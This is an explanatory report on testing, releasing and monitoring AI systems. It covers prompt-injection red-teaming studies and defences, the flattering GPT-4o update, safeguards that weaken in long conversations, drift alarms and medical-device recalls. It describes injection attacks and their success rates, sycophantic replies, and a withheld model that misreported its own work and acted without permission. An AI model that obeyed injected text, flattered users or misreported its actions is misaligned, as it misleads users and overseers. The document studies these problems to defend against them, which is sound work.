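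In *GPT-Red* (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI rewarded an attacking model for successful injections, and defending models for resisting them and finishing their tasks. It then used the attacking model's attacks to train GPT-5.6. In one exercise with scenarios kept out of training, fewer than 4% of the attacking model's attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded. On other sets of difficult attacks and unfamiliar tasks, GPT-5.6 resisted between just over 50% and 89% of attacks, so a buyer who saw only the first figure would get a much better impression of the model.

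In *Scaling Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks with Agent Swarms*, Kurakin, Karande and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested a stronger attacker. They set 16 AI agents to work on each of 100 scenarios, sharing notes and making up to 320 attempts between them. When Gemini 4 Argon was both attacker and defender, the defender held out for 150 attempts in 87% of scenarios, but for all 320 in only 66%. The six other models tested held out in 10% or fewer. When three weaker Gemini models attacked instead, Argon resisted all of them for 150 attempts. A good result can therefore become outdated when a better attacker appears, even if the defending model hasn't changed.

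The 66% probably understates how well a finished product would resist theft. The researchers switched off the defences outside the model. The attackers' goals were also harmless actions, such as recording someone's blood pressure, which a model is less likely to treat as suspicious. And the attackers saw how the model responded to each attempt. A stranger who emails Maya usually can't see that, but could practise on their own copy of the same assistant.

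The setting matters as much as the model. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of an older model, Claude Opus 4.6, none of 200 attempts succeeded in a restricted programming environment. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and at least one of 200 attempts succeeded 78.6% of the time without extra safeguards and 57.1% with them. The developer of an email assistant therefore can't rely on a result from a programming tool.

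Even a very low success rate can matter because attackers can reach many people. If a planted email works one time in a thousand and goes to 100,000 users of the same assistant, it will succeed about 100 times on average. The outcome could be much worse than average, because an email that works on one copy of a model is likely to work on others.

### OpenAI's approach

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) compares prompt injection to the tricks that people play on customer-service staff. A company expects callers to deceive its employees sometimes, so it trains the employees and also caps the refunds they can give. OpenAI likewise trains its models to refuse injected instructions and limits the consequences if they don't. It considers filters on incoming text insufficient, because recognising a well-written attack is as hard as recognising a lie. In 2025,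 outside researchers reported an attack that looked like an ordinary work email about restructuring and succeeded in half of the tests.

OpenAI's developers look for *sources*, through which an attacker can influence the model, and *sinks*, which are abilities, such as following a link, that become dangerous in the wrong context. In ChatGPT, a safeguard called Safe Url is meant to detect when the assistant is about to send information from the conversation to a third party. It then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and prompts the assistant to find another way.

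CaMeL stops untrusted text from choosing the assistant's actions. OpenAI lets the model read the text and decide what to do, then checks certain actions. OpenAI's approach suits open-ended work, such as research across many websites, where nobody can write the plan in advance. But it depends more than CaMeL does on the model's judgement, on the software recognising private information, and on users reading what they approve. Safe Url deals only with information leaving the conversation, so an attack that deletes a file or distorts a summary needs a different safeguard.

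OpenAI expects that a sufficiently intelligent model would resist such tricks better than a person would. Recent models have improved, which supports this, but Kurakin and colleagues' results suggest that attackers improve too. For a system with access to private data, limits outside the model are still the safer choice, and a developer can combine them with a more resistant model.

### Hallucination and declining to answer

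A language model can hallucinate without an attacker. It learns to continue text plausibly, and a wrong dose for an obscure medicine can look much like the correct one. The model can learn facts that follow patterns, such as how to spell a plural, but facts such as a stranger's birthday follow no pattern, so a model that saw the date once or never can only guess.

Later training could teach the model to admit when it doesn't know an answer, but the usual way of scoring answers discourages this. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) makes this argument. Most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Suppose two models each know 60 of 100 answers. One declines the other 40 questions and scores 60. The other guesses, gets a quarter of them right and scores 70, but gives 30 false answers. Developers who choose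 models by such scores will prefer the one that guesses.

A penalty for wrong answers changes this. If a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses c points, a model with probability p of being right should answer only when:

p − c(1 − p) > 0, which gives p > c/(1 + c)

With no penalty, any guess is worth making. With a penalty of 9 points, the model should answer only if it is more than 90% sure, and with a penalty of 99 points, only if it is more than 99% sure. Kalai and colleagues suggest stating the penalty in the test's instructions so that a model can adjust its caution. A deployer can use the same formula to set a confidence threshold. For the pharmacy, the penalty should be far higher for a blood thinner than for a skin cream.

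Suppose the pharmacy assistant gives a confidence level with each of 1,000 answers about doses. The level is 99% for 600 answers, 90% for 250 and 60% for 150, and these levels match how often the answers are right.

| Rule | Questions answered | Wrong answers | Share of answers that are right | Correct answers withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer everything | 1,000 | 91 | 90.9% | 0 |
| Decline below 80% confidence | 850 | 31 | 96.4% | 90 |
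| Decline below 95% confidence | 600 | 6 | 99.0% | 315 |

For every 1,000 questions, the first threshold prevents 60 wrong answers and withholds 90 correct ones. Raising it to 95% prevents only 25 more wrong answers and withholds another 225 correct ones. The higher threshold may still be worthwhile for dangerous medicines, but it sends 400 of the 1,000 questions to a pharmacist, and nobody answers the phone at night. If the chain gets 100,000 such questions a month, it needs enough staff for 40,000 calls.

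The calculation also depends on the confidence levels being accurate. One way to estimate confidence is to ask the model the same question several times and see how often its answers agree. This can reveal a random guess, but a model that learned an outdated dose may repeat it every time, so this backup shares the model's weakness. Ordinary software that compares the dose with the official table would catch the error, if the table is up to date and the software has identified the right medicine.

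A deployer choosing between models can compare how often each one guesses by taking the questions it fails to answer correctly and calculating the share it answers wrongly instead of declining. This rate doesn't measure how many wrong answers a customer would see, which also depends on how many questions the model answers correctly. A model that gets 80 of 100 questions right and guesses on half of the rest gives 10 wrong answers. One that gets 40 right and guesses on 15% of the rest gives 9, but it also declines 51 questions. The rate also doesn't measure how many of the declined questions the model could have answered correctly. Before choosing a model, the pharmacy chain should count correct, wrong and declined answers separately on its own questions, then ask the declined questions again with an instruction to answer anyway. If most of those answers are right, the model declines more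 often than the chain needs.

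## Deciding on release and stating the limits

Even a well-designed system keeps some of its weaknesses, so someone has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release and tell deployers and users which weaknesses remain. Companies often make this decision close to a launch date, after months of work. A team is more likely to resist the pressure to release if it has written a release rule beforehand.

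### What a release rule needs

The release rule needs a measure for each serious weakness on the team's list, a threshold that the team sets before seeing any results, and a named person with the authority to stop the launch. It should also set out how that person will weigh unquantified doubts.

The pharmacy chain might use the rule below. The first two thresholds come from its earlier estimates of what customers do with wrong answers and allow one injury a month by each route.

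| Weakness | Test | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers about doses the assistant knows poorly | 300 new questions | No errors, which supports a rate of 1% or less |
| Giving up a correct dose when a customer objects | 600 new conversations | No failures, which supports a rate of 0.5% or less |
| Missing an emergency | 300 messages that describe an emergency and 300 that don't | No missed emergencies and at most 15 needless referrals |

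The chief pharmacist can stop the launch, and the head of the website can't overrule her. In the chain's earlier test, the assistant gave up 9% of its correct answers, so it would fail the second row by a wide margin. The chain would have to hold it back or redesign it, for example by having ordinary software show the official dose beside every answer.

A measure should match the setting in which the model will be used, because an average can hide much higher rates in some settings. Willison quotes an Anthropic analysis of conversations in which people asked its model Claude for personal guidance. Claude was sycophantic in 9% of them overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality. A company that built a relationship adviser on Claude would underestimate the problem if it relied on the overall figure.

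A fixed threshold is also safer than a comparison with the previous version, which lets small declines add up. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) reports that the share of unsafe responses to difficult requests for sexual content involving minors rose across four successive models, from 7.6% to 9.2%, 15.5% and then 19.0%. OpenAI described the fourth model as comparable to the third because the difference was not statistically significant. A later update brought the rate down to about 1%, but with a fixed limit of, say, 10%, OpenAI would have caught the problem at the third model, before either it or the fourth reached users.

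### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because it flattered users too much. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives an unusually open account of how this happened.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, discouraged sycophancy. But no release test measured it. The safety tests that could block a launch mostly concerned direct harm by malicious users. OpenAI was also developing tests for hallucination and deception, but used them mainly to track progress.

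The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One rewarded the model during training for answers like those users had marked with a thumbs-up. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

The finished model did well in offline tests, which use a fixed set of prompts, and in an A/B test, which gives the new version to a small share of users and compares the results. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) reports that people who tried it were also more likely to come back daily. None of this was evidence against sycophancy, because people tend to prefer answers that agree with them, so a trial that measures what they like will tend to favour a flattering model.

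Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. OpenAI writes that the testers did not explicitly flag sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy in this version. If so, the doubt was specific enough to test, and OpenAI's competitor Anthropic had built a test for sycophancy in 2022. OpenAI weighed the testers' doubts against the good numbers and launched the model.

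The release began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) lists a user-reported reply that praised a person who had stopped taking medication and was hearing radio signals through the walls.

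Restoring the earlier version did not fully solve the problem, because it was one of the last couple of updates that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had called too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI kept it because an older version would have lost gains in mathematics, science and coding. A team that relies on being able to reverse a launch should check beforehand that the earlier version meets the same thresholds.

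### Which promises later releases show

OpenAI promised changes to its release process, including these:

- test for sycophancy before release
- let problems such as hallucination, deception and personality block a launch, even without a precise measure
- give hands-on testing more weight, and sometimes let volunteers try a model early
- improve the offline tests and user trials
- announce small updates too, with their known limitations

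The test for sycophancy appeared within months. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports a score of 0.052 for the model that replaced GPT-4o and 0.145 for GPT-4o (lower is better). In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training, which makes these results harder to interpret. *GPT-5s Are Alive* argues that such training could teach a model to flatter people less noticeably. A separate test with a different method would be better evidence. The system cards for ChatGPT's default models in May and August 2026 include simulated conversations about emotional reliance and mental health, but no separate sycophancy score. OpenAI may measure it internally, but a deployer can't compare the results.

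The clearest case of blocking came in September 2026, when OpenAI decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was more capable than earlier ones, but was less honest than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done and more likely to go ahead with tasks without asking permission. OpenAI had promised to consider behavioural problems like these, but they concern a model that acts on its own, so the case doesn't show whether a doubt about a chatbot's tone would now stop a launch.

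In August, OpenAI decided to release a new version of ChatGPT even though it did significantly worse than the previous one in simulated conversations about self-harm. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026) reports that the share of its messages that broke the company's policy rose from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released it because trials with real users had shown no increase in undesirable responses, and said it would investigate the difference.

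This was a better reason than the one in 2025, since the trials counted bad responses and not just what people liked. The simulated conversations were also deliberately difficult, so 9.9% is not the rate in ordinary use. But a trial can miss a change in something rare. If bad responses occurred in one of every 100,000 conversations and the rate tripled, a trial with 100,000 conversations would produce about three bad responses instead of one, a difference that could easily be chance. The card doesn't give the size of the trial, so an outsider can't tell how reassuring its result was.

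Testing appears to be improving. *GPT-5.4 Thinking* describes a test run before the model's release in March 2026. OpenAI took real conversations with an earlier model, removed identifying details and had the new model write the last reply. This can reveal a change in behaviour before any user sees it, although it covers only one reply per conversation.

OpenAI has done less well on its promise about limitations. In its *Model Release Notes*, the entry for a June 2025 voice update lists known limitations, but the short entries for the February, March and May 2026 updates to ChatGPT's default model list none. The notes also don't mention an early trial for volunteers, though OpenAI could have run one without listing it. Georgetown Law pointed out in July 2025 that OpenAI had not disclosed who approved the GPT-4o update, what threshold it had to meet, or how anyone had verified the fixes.

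### The cost of blocking

Holding back a release can also harm people, because they keep using the older version. OpenAI reports that the model it released in August 2026 made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on difficult prompts, including medical and legal ones. Delaying it over the self-harm result would have left users with the less accurate model.

A team can sometimes measure the harm from releasing and the harm from waiting in the same units. Suppose the pharmacy's assistant is already in use and a new version halves its errors on difficult doses. By the chain's earlier estimates, that would prevent 2.5 injuries a month, so each month of needless delay would leave 2.5 injuries unprevented. But if the new version also abandons 12% of correct doses when customers object, instead of 9%, it would cause six more injuries a month. The chain should then wait, or find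 a way to keep the improvement without the new problem.

Strict thresholds also block good systems. An assistant that gives up only 0.2% of correct doses, well under the chain's limit of 0.5%, would still fail at least once in 600 conversations about 70% of the time. With a larger test of 1,550 conversations, the chain could allow three failures and still support the claim that the rate is 0.5% or less. The same assistant would pass that test about 62% of the time.

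Vague doubts are harder to handle, because experts who test a product for days will nearly always dislike something. Suppose 10 of 200 updates have a serious problem, and testers have doubts about 7 of those and 38 of the 190 good ones. Only 7 of the 45 doubts, or 16%, are correct. If the company stopped a launch for every doubt, it would delay 38 good updates to catch 7 bad ones, but if it ignored them all, it would release all 10 bad ones.

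A doubt should therefore lead to a short investigation. The tester supplies a few conversations that seem wrong, and colleagues have perhaps three days to name the suspected weakness and build a stress test for it. If the test confirms the doubt, the threshold applies. If nobody can turn the doubt into a test, the person in charge decides whether to release the model and writes down the reason. After a year or two, these records also show whose doubts tend to be right. Testers of GPT-4o were already uneasy about how sycophantic the model was, and a three-day investigation would have been a small delay.

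### Model cards and instructions for use

Deployers need to know about the weaknesses that remain after release. To inform them, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It was a short document covering the model's intended use, training and test data, performance, ethical considerations and caveats. They wanted developers to report performance separately for different groups of people and conditions, because a good average can hide poor results for one group. Developers widely adopted model cards but often left them incomplete, and only about 2% of the cards on Hugging Face contain anything substantive about risks.

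A deployer needs both a model card, which describes the model, and instructions for use, which explain what to do with the product, including whom to use it for, what to check and when to stop. For example, a card might report that a model is less accurate in Polish, and the instructions would then tell a pharmacy to send questions in Polish to a pharmacist. Some laws require such instructions.

Suppose the chain sells its assistant to a smaller pharmacy with this warning:

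> The assistant may occasionally give inaccurate information, so important answers should be checked.

The smaller pharmacy can't act on this, because it doesn't say which answers are important, how often they are wrong or who should check them. A usable version would be:

> When a customer objected once to a correct dose, the October 2026 version abandoned it in 36 of 400 tests (9%). Deployers should show the official dose beside every answer, send any customer who disputes it to a pharmacist, and repeat the test after every model update. We have not tested repeated objections or languages other than English.

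A useful statement of a limitation gives the triggering condition, the failure, its rate, the version, the action to take and what nobody has tested. If reading the statement wouldn't change what a deployer does, it needs more detail.

Real statements often fall between these two. When OpenAI updated its voice feature in June 2025, it warned of occasional drops in audio quality that were more noticeable with "certain voice options". A company could have avoided those voices if the warning had named them.

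Test results can mislead deployers as well. OpenAI explains in its system cards that many of the test prompts come from cases that earlier models handled badly, so the error rates don't apply to ordinary use. Deployers should also note the date of the card they rely on. The change log of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) shows that OpenAI corrected some health scores 19 days after publication because it had set up the test wrongly.

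### Whether warnings work

Users rarely read a model card, so developers also put warnings in the product. *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models* (Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou, 2025) measured how often chatbots' medical answers included one. The researchers asked models from several years 500 questions, three times each, and looked for statements that the model was not a medical professional or could not give medical advice. Such statements appeared in 26.3% of answers from the 2022 model and 0.97% from the 2025 models.

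The decline is probably real, but its size is uncertain. The figure for 2022 comes from a single model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, and results varied widely between companies. One Google model from 2024 included a disclaimer in 57.2% of its answers. The count also excluded advice to see a doctor, which may help a patient more than a statement that the chatbot is not a doctor.

For questions about medical images, the paper reports that the disclaimer rate fell from 19.6% in 2023 to 1.05% in 2025. The 2025 figure doesn't match the paper's own results for individual models. Google's 2025 model gave disclaimers for 26% to 69% of images, depending on the type of image, and the average across all four 2025 models is about 10%.

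For a pharmacy, the most relevant result is that even the 2022 model included a disclaimer in only 0.3% of its answers about medicines, compared with 80.7% of those about mental health. Newer releases are unlikely to have reversed the decline in disclaimers. In March 2026, OpenAI advertised an update partly for reducing unnecessary caveats, although a caveat can be any qualification, not just a medical disclaimer.

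Sharma and colleagues measured whether warnings were present, not whether they changed what people did. Kim, Liao and colleagues (2024) provide some evidence on that in *"I'm Not Sure, But..."*. They gave 404 people medical questions, most of them with answers from a fictional AI search engine. When the answers expressed uncertainty in the first person, people agreed with them less often and got more questions right, although they still followed some wrong answers. Impersonal wording such as "It's not clear, but" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

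A warning can help if people notice it and it identifies which answers to doubt. The same sentence under every answer can't identify them. ChatGPT's website carried a small notice that it could make mistakes, but Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe people who still believed its most extravagant statements, such as that they were living in a computer simulation. These cases can't show how many other people the notice helped. Sharma and colleagues recommend including a disclaimer in every medical answer and adapting it to how serious the question is. Adapting it is probably more useful than including it every time, because people tend to stop reading a message they always see.

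### Human review in the fine print

As a safeguard, many companies rely on a statement that a person makes the final decision. *The bait and switch behind AI risk prediction tools* argues that vendors sell AI risk prediction tools on the promise of full automation, then point to the fine print about human review when something goes wrong.

Toronto used an AI tool to predict when its beaches would be safe for swimming. The developer claimed over 90% accuracy, but on most days when the water was unsafe, the beaches stayed open. Both can be true, because if the water is unsafe on 10 days in 100, a tool that always predicts safe water is 90% accurate and never catches a problem. Officials defended the tool by saying that a human always made the final decision, but did not answer when asked how often that person had overruled it. Epic similarly defended its sepsis alert by pointing to the clinical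 procedures around it, although the alert's false alarms gave staff more work.

The essay also cites two researchers who criticise human oversight more generally. Ben Green argues that oversight can make a faulty tool seem legitimate and give people a false sense of security. Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for an automated system's mistakes without a fair chance to prevent them.

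Experiments support the worry that reviewers miss a lot. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast X-rays alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right 20% of the time and the most experienced 46%. The results show that even experts with time to look at each image can fail to correct a machine's mistakes, though not how often a real product would mislead them, because the researchers planted the wrong suggestions. The staff who upheld most of the cheating flags in the English exam for visa applicants may have had the same difficulty.

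Review can still be worthwhile, but a deployer has to measure it like any other safeguard. If the pharmacy chain had pharmacists approve the assistant's drafts, it could add 50 drafts with known wrong doses to their queue and use software to keep those drafts from reaching customers. If the pharmacists corrected 40, review would catch about 80% of such errors, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 67% to 89%. The chain should run the test at the busiest time of day, since a pharmacist with 20 seconds per draft will probably catch fewer errors. Its instructions for use could then state the catch rate and the number of drafts an hour at which it holds, so the smaller pharmacy would know how many pharmacists it needs.

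## Watching the system after release

A system that passed every release test can still fail later, because its users, their surroundings and the supplier's model all change. The team has to keep checking it, often without knowing which of its answers were right. A hospital may wait weeks for a diagnosis that confirms or contradicts a prediction, and the pharmacy chain may never learn that a customer took the wrong dose.

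### What to watch when outcomes are missing

| Signal | In the pharmacy | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs | The mix of medicines and languages; medicine names that the software can't find in the dose table | A new correct answer to a familiar question |
| Outputs | The share of questions that the assistant declines or refers to a pharmacist | Wrong answers that look normal |
| Confidence | The share of answers below the confidence threshold | Confident mistakes |
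| Complaints | Customers' reports and calls to pharmacists | Customers who never find out that an answer was wrong |
| Checked sample | 300 random answers a week, which pharmacists grade | Rare failures |

In the four hospital systems that Kopanitsa followed, monitoring outcomes gave later warning than monitoring missing and late inputs, because staff took time to record the outcomes.

Only the checked sample measures accuracy directly. If the assistant normally gets 1% of answers wrong, a weekly sample of 300 will contain about three errors. An alarm set at eight errors would then go off by chance roughly once every year and a half. If the error rate rises to 3%, the alarm has a 68% chance of going off in the first week and about a 90% chance within two. If the rate only doubles, the chance is about 26% a week, so the chain would typically need a month to notice.

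Pharmacists should also read answers that look suspicious, such as low-confidence answers or ones that drew a complaint. They will find more errors per hour this way. They should count these answers separately, because adding them to the random sample would exaggerate the error rate.

Outcomes can mislead even when they are known, because a useful prediction can prompt treatment that prevents the predicted outcome. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* points out that the more good a model does in this way, the worse it appears. A hospital could withhold the predictions for a few randomly chosen patients and measure the model's accuracy on them, but those patients might miss a treatment that has become standard.

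### A drift test, step by step

Grading answers takes time, so teams also use automatic tests for drift, a distribution shift that develops after release. A common one is the population stability index (PSI):

1. Divide an input into groups and calculate each group's share, e, during a period when the system worked well.
2. Calculate each group's share, a, in the new data.
3. For each group, calculate (a − e) × ln(a/e). The result is never negative.
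4. Add the results, and raise an alarm if the total exceeds a chosen level, often 0.2.

The pharmacy chain could apply it to the medicines that customers ask about:

| Medicine | Usual share | This week | (a − e) × ln(a/e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Painkillers | 40% | 30% | 0.029 |
| Colds and allergies | 30% | 22% | 0.025 |
| Heart medicines | 10% | 28% | 0.185 |
| Other | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.239 |

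The total is above 0.2, so the alarm goes off. Whether customers are getting more wrong answers depends on how well the assistant handles heart medicines, which the test doesn't measure. In every row below, it gets 1% of answers about other medicines wrong:

| What happened | PSI | Wrong answers before | Wrong answers after |
|---|---|---|---|
| More questions about heart medicines, with 1% of answers wrong | 0.24 | 1% | 1% |
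| More questions about heart medicines, with 6% of answers wrong | 0.24 | 1.5% | 2.4% |
| The same questions as before, but a new model version raises errors on heart medicines from 6% to 20% | 0 | 1.5% | 2.9% |

The alarm goes off unnecessarily in the first row and fails to go off in the last, where accuracy falls most. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that measures of input drift correlate only weakly with actual performance losses. A drift alarm is therefore a reason to grade more answers, but the lack of one doesn't justify grading fewer.

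Small samples cause false alarms too. In *When Drift Detectors Cry Wolf*, Singh (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring with no drift in the data. With 10 groups and a threshold of 0.2, the PSI raised an alarm on all 30 days when each day had 50 records, on 29 days with 100 records, and on fewer than two with 200. Even without drift, the PSI for a single input averages about (groups − 1)/records, which is 0.18 for 10 groups and 50 records. Singh's data had 14 inputs, so at least one was likely to cross 0.2 by chance.

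Other tests had few false alarms at any sample size, but one of them, maximum mean discrepancy, also missed nearly all the drift that Singh added. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which compares two distributions of a single quantity, did best. It detected large shifts in people's ages on up to 90% of days.

Checking many inputs also makes false alarms more likely. If a team runs 14 independent tests a day, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, at least one will go off on about half of all days. Teams usually correct for this by dividing the 5% by the number of tests, which makes real drift harder to detect. Singh writes that this correction substantially reduced false alarms, but the detailed results list identical counts with and without it, so the experiment doesn't support that conclusion.

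#### An alarm for harmful changes only

In *Reliably detecting model failures in deployment without labels*, Nguyen, Shui and colleagues (2025) designed an alarm to ignore harmless drift. Their method, D3M, generates many slightly different versions of a model's predictions. Before release, it measures how far these versions disagree with the main model on familiar data. After release, it repeats the measurement on new data and raises an alarm if the disagreement is unusually high. The versions should disagree more where the training data did not determine the answer.

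Researchers tested D3M on a model trained on hospital records from before 2018 to predict deaths within 14 days. The data shifted in later years, but accuracy hardly fell and D3M gave few alarms. When they trained a model on patients aged 18 to 52 and added older patients to the test, accuracy fell and D3M detected it. D3M was less dependable with little data. On heart-disease records from new hospitals, it detected the problem 69% of the time from 50 patients, and the rate varied widely between runs. It also can't detect when the correct answer changes. If a regulator halves a dose, all the versions of the model may still agree on the old one.

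### Seven hospitals in Toronto

*Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) tested a drift alarm on the records of 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. A model predicted each day whether a patient would die in hospital within two weeks. The researchers trained it on records from 2010 to 2018, then ran it on records from March 2019 to August 2020 as though it were in use. The alarm compared the model's predictions in a moving 14-day window with its predictions on earlier data, so it didn't need to know which patients had died.

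It was hard to predict which changes would matter. In February 2015, two hospitals switched to a more sensitive version of the troponin test, which detects heart damage, and the researchers found no shift. At another hospital, the numbers of BNP and D-dimer blood tests fell, and the researchers found a shift in both cases. After the BNP change, the model's AUC, which measures how well it ranks patients by risk, fell by 0.26 for patients with nervous-system diseases. A team that watched only for new equipment would have missed this.

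The researchers found no shift over the COVID-19 period as a whole, but with the 14-day window they detected one in April 2020, during the first wave. Averaging over a long period can hide a short crisis, although a short window contains fewer patients and gives noisier results.

Some of the paper's figures are doubtful. It dates the BNP change to 2015 and the D-dimer change to 2018, then swaps the dates. It also reports that retraining the model after drift alarms raised its AUC by 0.44 during the pandemic, compared with leaving it unchanged. Since an AUC can't exceed 1, the unchanged model would have scored at most 0.56, barely better than chance. Yet the paper reports AUCs of 0.75 to 0.87 for the main diagnostic groups in 2019 and 2020. The 0.44 is probably an error, so the study is weak evidence for how much retraining helps. Subasri and colleagues also found that training for too long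 at each update made the model forget older patterns.

### Safeguards that weaken in long conversations

Drift tests compare large groups of inputs, so they are poorly suited to detecting a weakness that appears late in a single conversation. Such cases were public before OpenAI described the problem. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) mentions a Belgian case with six weeks of chat with a bot called Eliza, and one involving the company Character.AI that reportedly developed over several months.

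On 26 August 2025, four months after withdrawing its flattering GPT-4o update, OpenAI acknowledged that ChatGPT's safeguards work less reliably in long conversations. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) explains that parts of the model's safety training may degrade as a conversation grows. ChatGPT might correctly recommend a suicide hotline at first, but after many messages give an answer that violates its safeguards. Relatives of several people who died by suicide after confiding in ChatGPT have sued the company. OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) reports that a California court had combined a number of mental-health cases into one proceeding by February 2026, and that lawyers planned to file more.

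#### The tests that followed

In October 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT's default model and built a set of long conversations that it expected models to handle badly. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that OpenAI's latest models stayed over 95% reliable in these conversations. In a separate test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, 91% of the new model's responses met OpenAI's standard, compared with 77% for the August version.

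The same post explains why monitoring real conversations isn't enough. OpenAI estimates that 0.05% of messages contain signs of suicidal thoughts. Suppose a detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. In a million messages, it would flag 450 correctly and 9,995 wrongly, so only about 4% of its alarms would be correct. But OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week, which would be about 1.35 million people at the 900 million weekly users it reported in February 2026.

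OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) compares three versions of the default model on difficult cases. It describes these tests as typically very long conversations that already contain bad replies from earlier models. The table gives the share of responses that stayed within OpenAI's policy:

| Test | August 2025 | October 2025 | November 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
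| Delusions, psychosis and mania | 25.1% | 94.4% | 88.3% |
| Emotional reliance | 68.8% | 98.6% | 94.5% |
| Self-harm: intent | 89.3% | 89.3% | 90.9% |
| Self-harm: instructions | 85.8% | 94.3% | 95.0% |

OpenAI created the tests in the first two rows with the October update, so it did not use them for the August release. They would have given OpenAI a clear warning about delusions and a weaker one about emotional reliance. But these tests, too, came from cases that existing models had handled badly, which makes an older model look worse. The self-harm results, which bear most directly on the deaths, differ much less between versions and don't show that an earlier test would have prevented any particular death.

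#### What OpenAI could have known

OpenAI wrote in August 2025 that it had learned "over time" that its safeguards could weaken. It gave no date, so an outsider can't tell whether it had known for weeks or years before the statement. But the earlier cases had given every chatbot company a reason to test long conversations.

Such a test needn't be large. In *The Slow Drift of Support*, Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.2 play 50 invented patients in conversations of up to 20 turns with DeepSeek-chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3. The first breach came after 9.21 turns on average when the patient followed a fixed script, and after 4.64 when the patient adapted to the chatbot's replies. A test of one or two messages would have missed most of these breaches. Many were promises such as "You will definitely be fine", which are less serious than instructions for self-harm. GPT-5.2 also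 judged every conversation, and the researchers checked only a sample by hand. The study still shows that a small team can look for this weakness without access to private chats.

#### Carrying context forward

In August 2025, OpenAI said it was researching safeguards that work across several conversations. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) describes the result, "safety summaries", which are short notes that a separate model writes about earlier signs of danger. If someone expresses suicidal intent in one chat and later asks an ambiguous question in another, ChatGPT can take the earlier chat into account. OpenAI keeps the notes for a limited time and uses them only for serious safety concerns.

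| Situation | Improvement in safe responses: suicide and self-harm | Improvement in safe responses: harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| One long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Several conversations (GPT-5.5 Instant) | 39% | 52% |

These percentages are reported without a baseline. An improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 40% to 60%, leaving a 40% failure rate, or from 60% to 90%, leaving 10%. The notes, which scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, can also be wrong, and a mistake in one could affect later conversations.

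Long conversations remain harder for models in general. *DistressBench* (Rein, Oathout and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models on 718 conversations with user messages written by clinicians. The models scored 68.5% on conversations with several turns and 74.2% on single messages, but length may not explain the whole gap because the longer conversations may also have covered harder situations. Even when a model met every criterion for recognising a crisis, it missed at least one recommended step towards help in 35.3% of conversations.

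### Recalls of medical devices

Medical devices leave a more systematic public record, because companies recall faulty products under the supervision of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Most AI devices reach the market by a route called 510(k), which doesn't require a new trial on patients.

| | Lee and colleagues | Ren and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| AI devices studied | 950 | 903 |
| Devices recalled | 60 (6.3%) | 43 (4.8%) |
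| Timing | 43.4% of recall events within 12 months of clearance | Median of 458 days from authorisation to recall |

In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices*, Lee, Kramer and colleagues (2025) counted 182 recall events for 60 AI-enabled devices. The share of recalls within the first year was about double that for all 510(k) devices. Errors in diagnosis or measurement caused 109 of the events. Devices without reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, medical specialty and clearance period.

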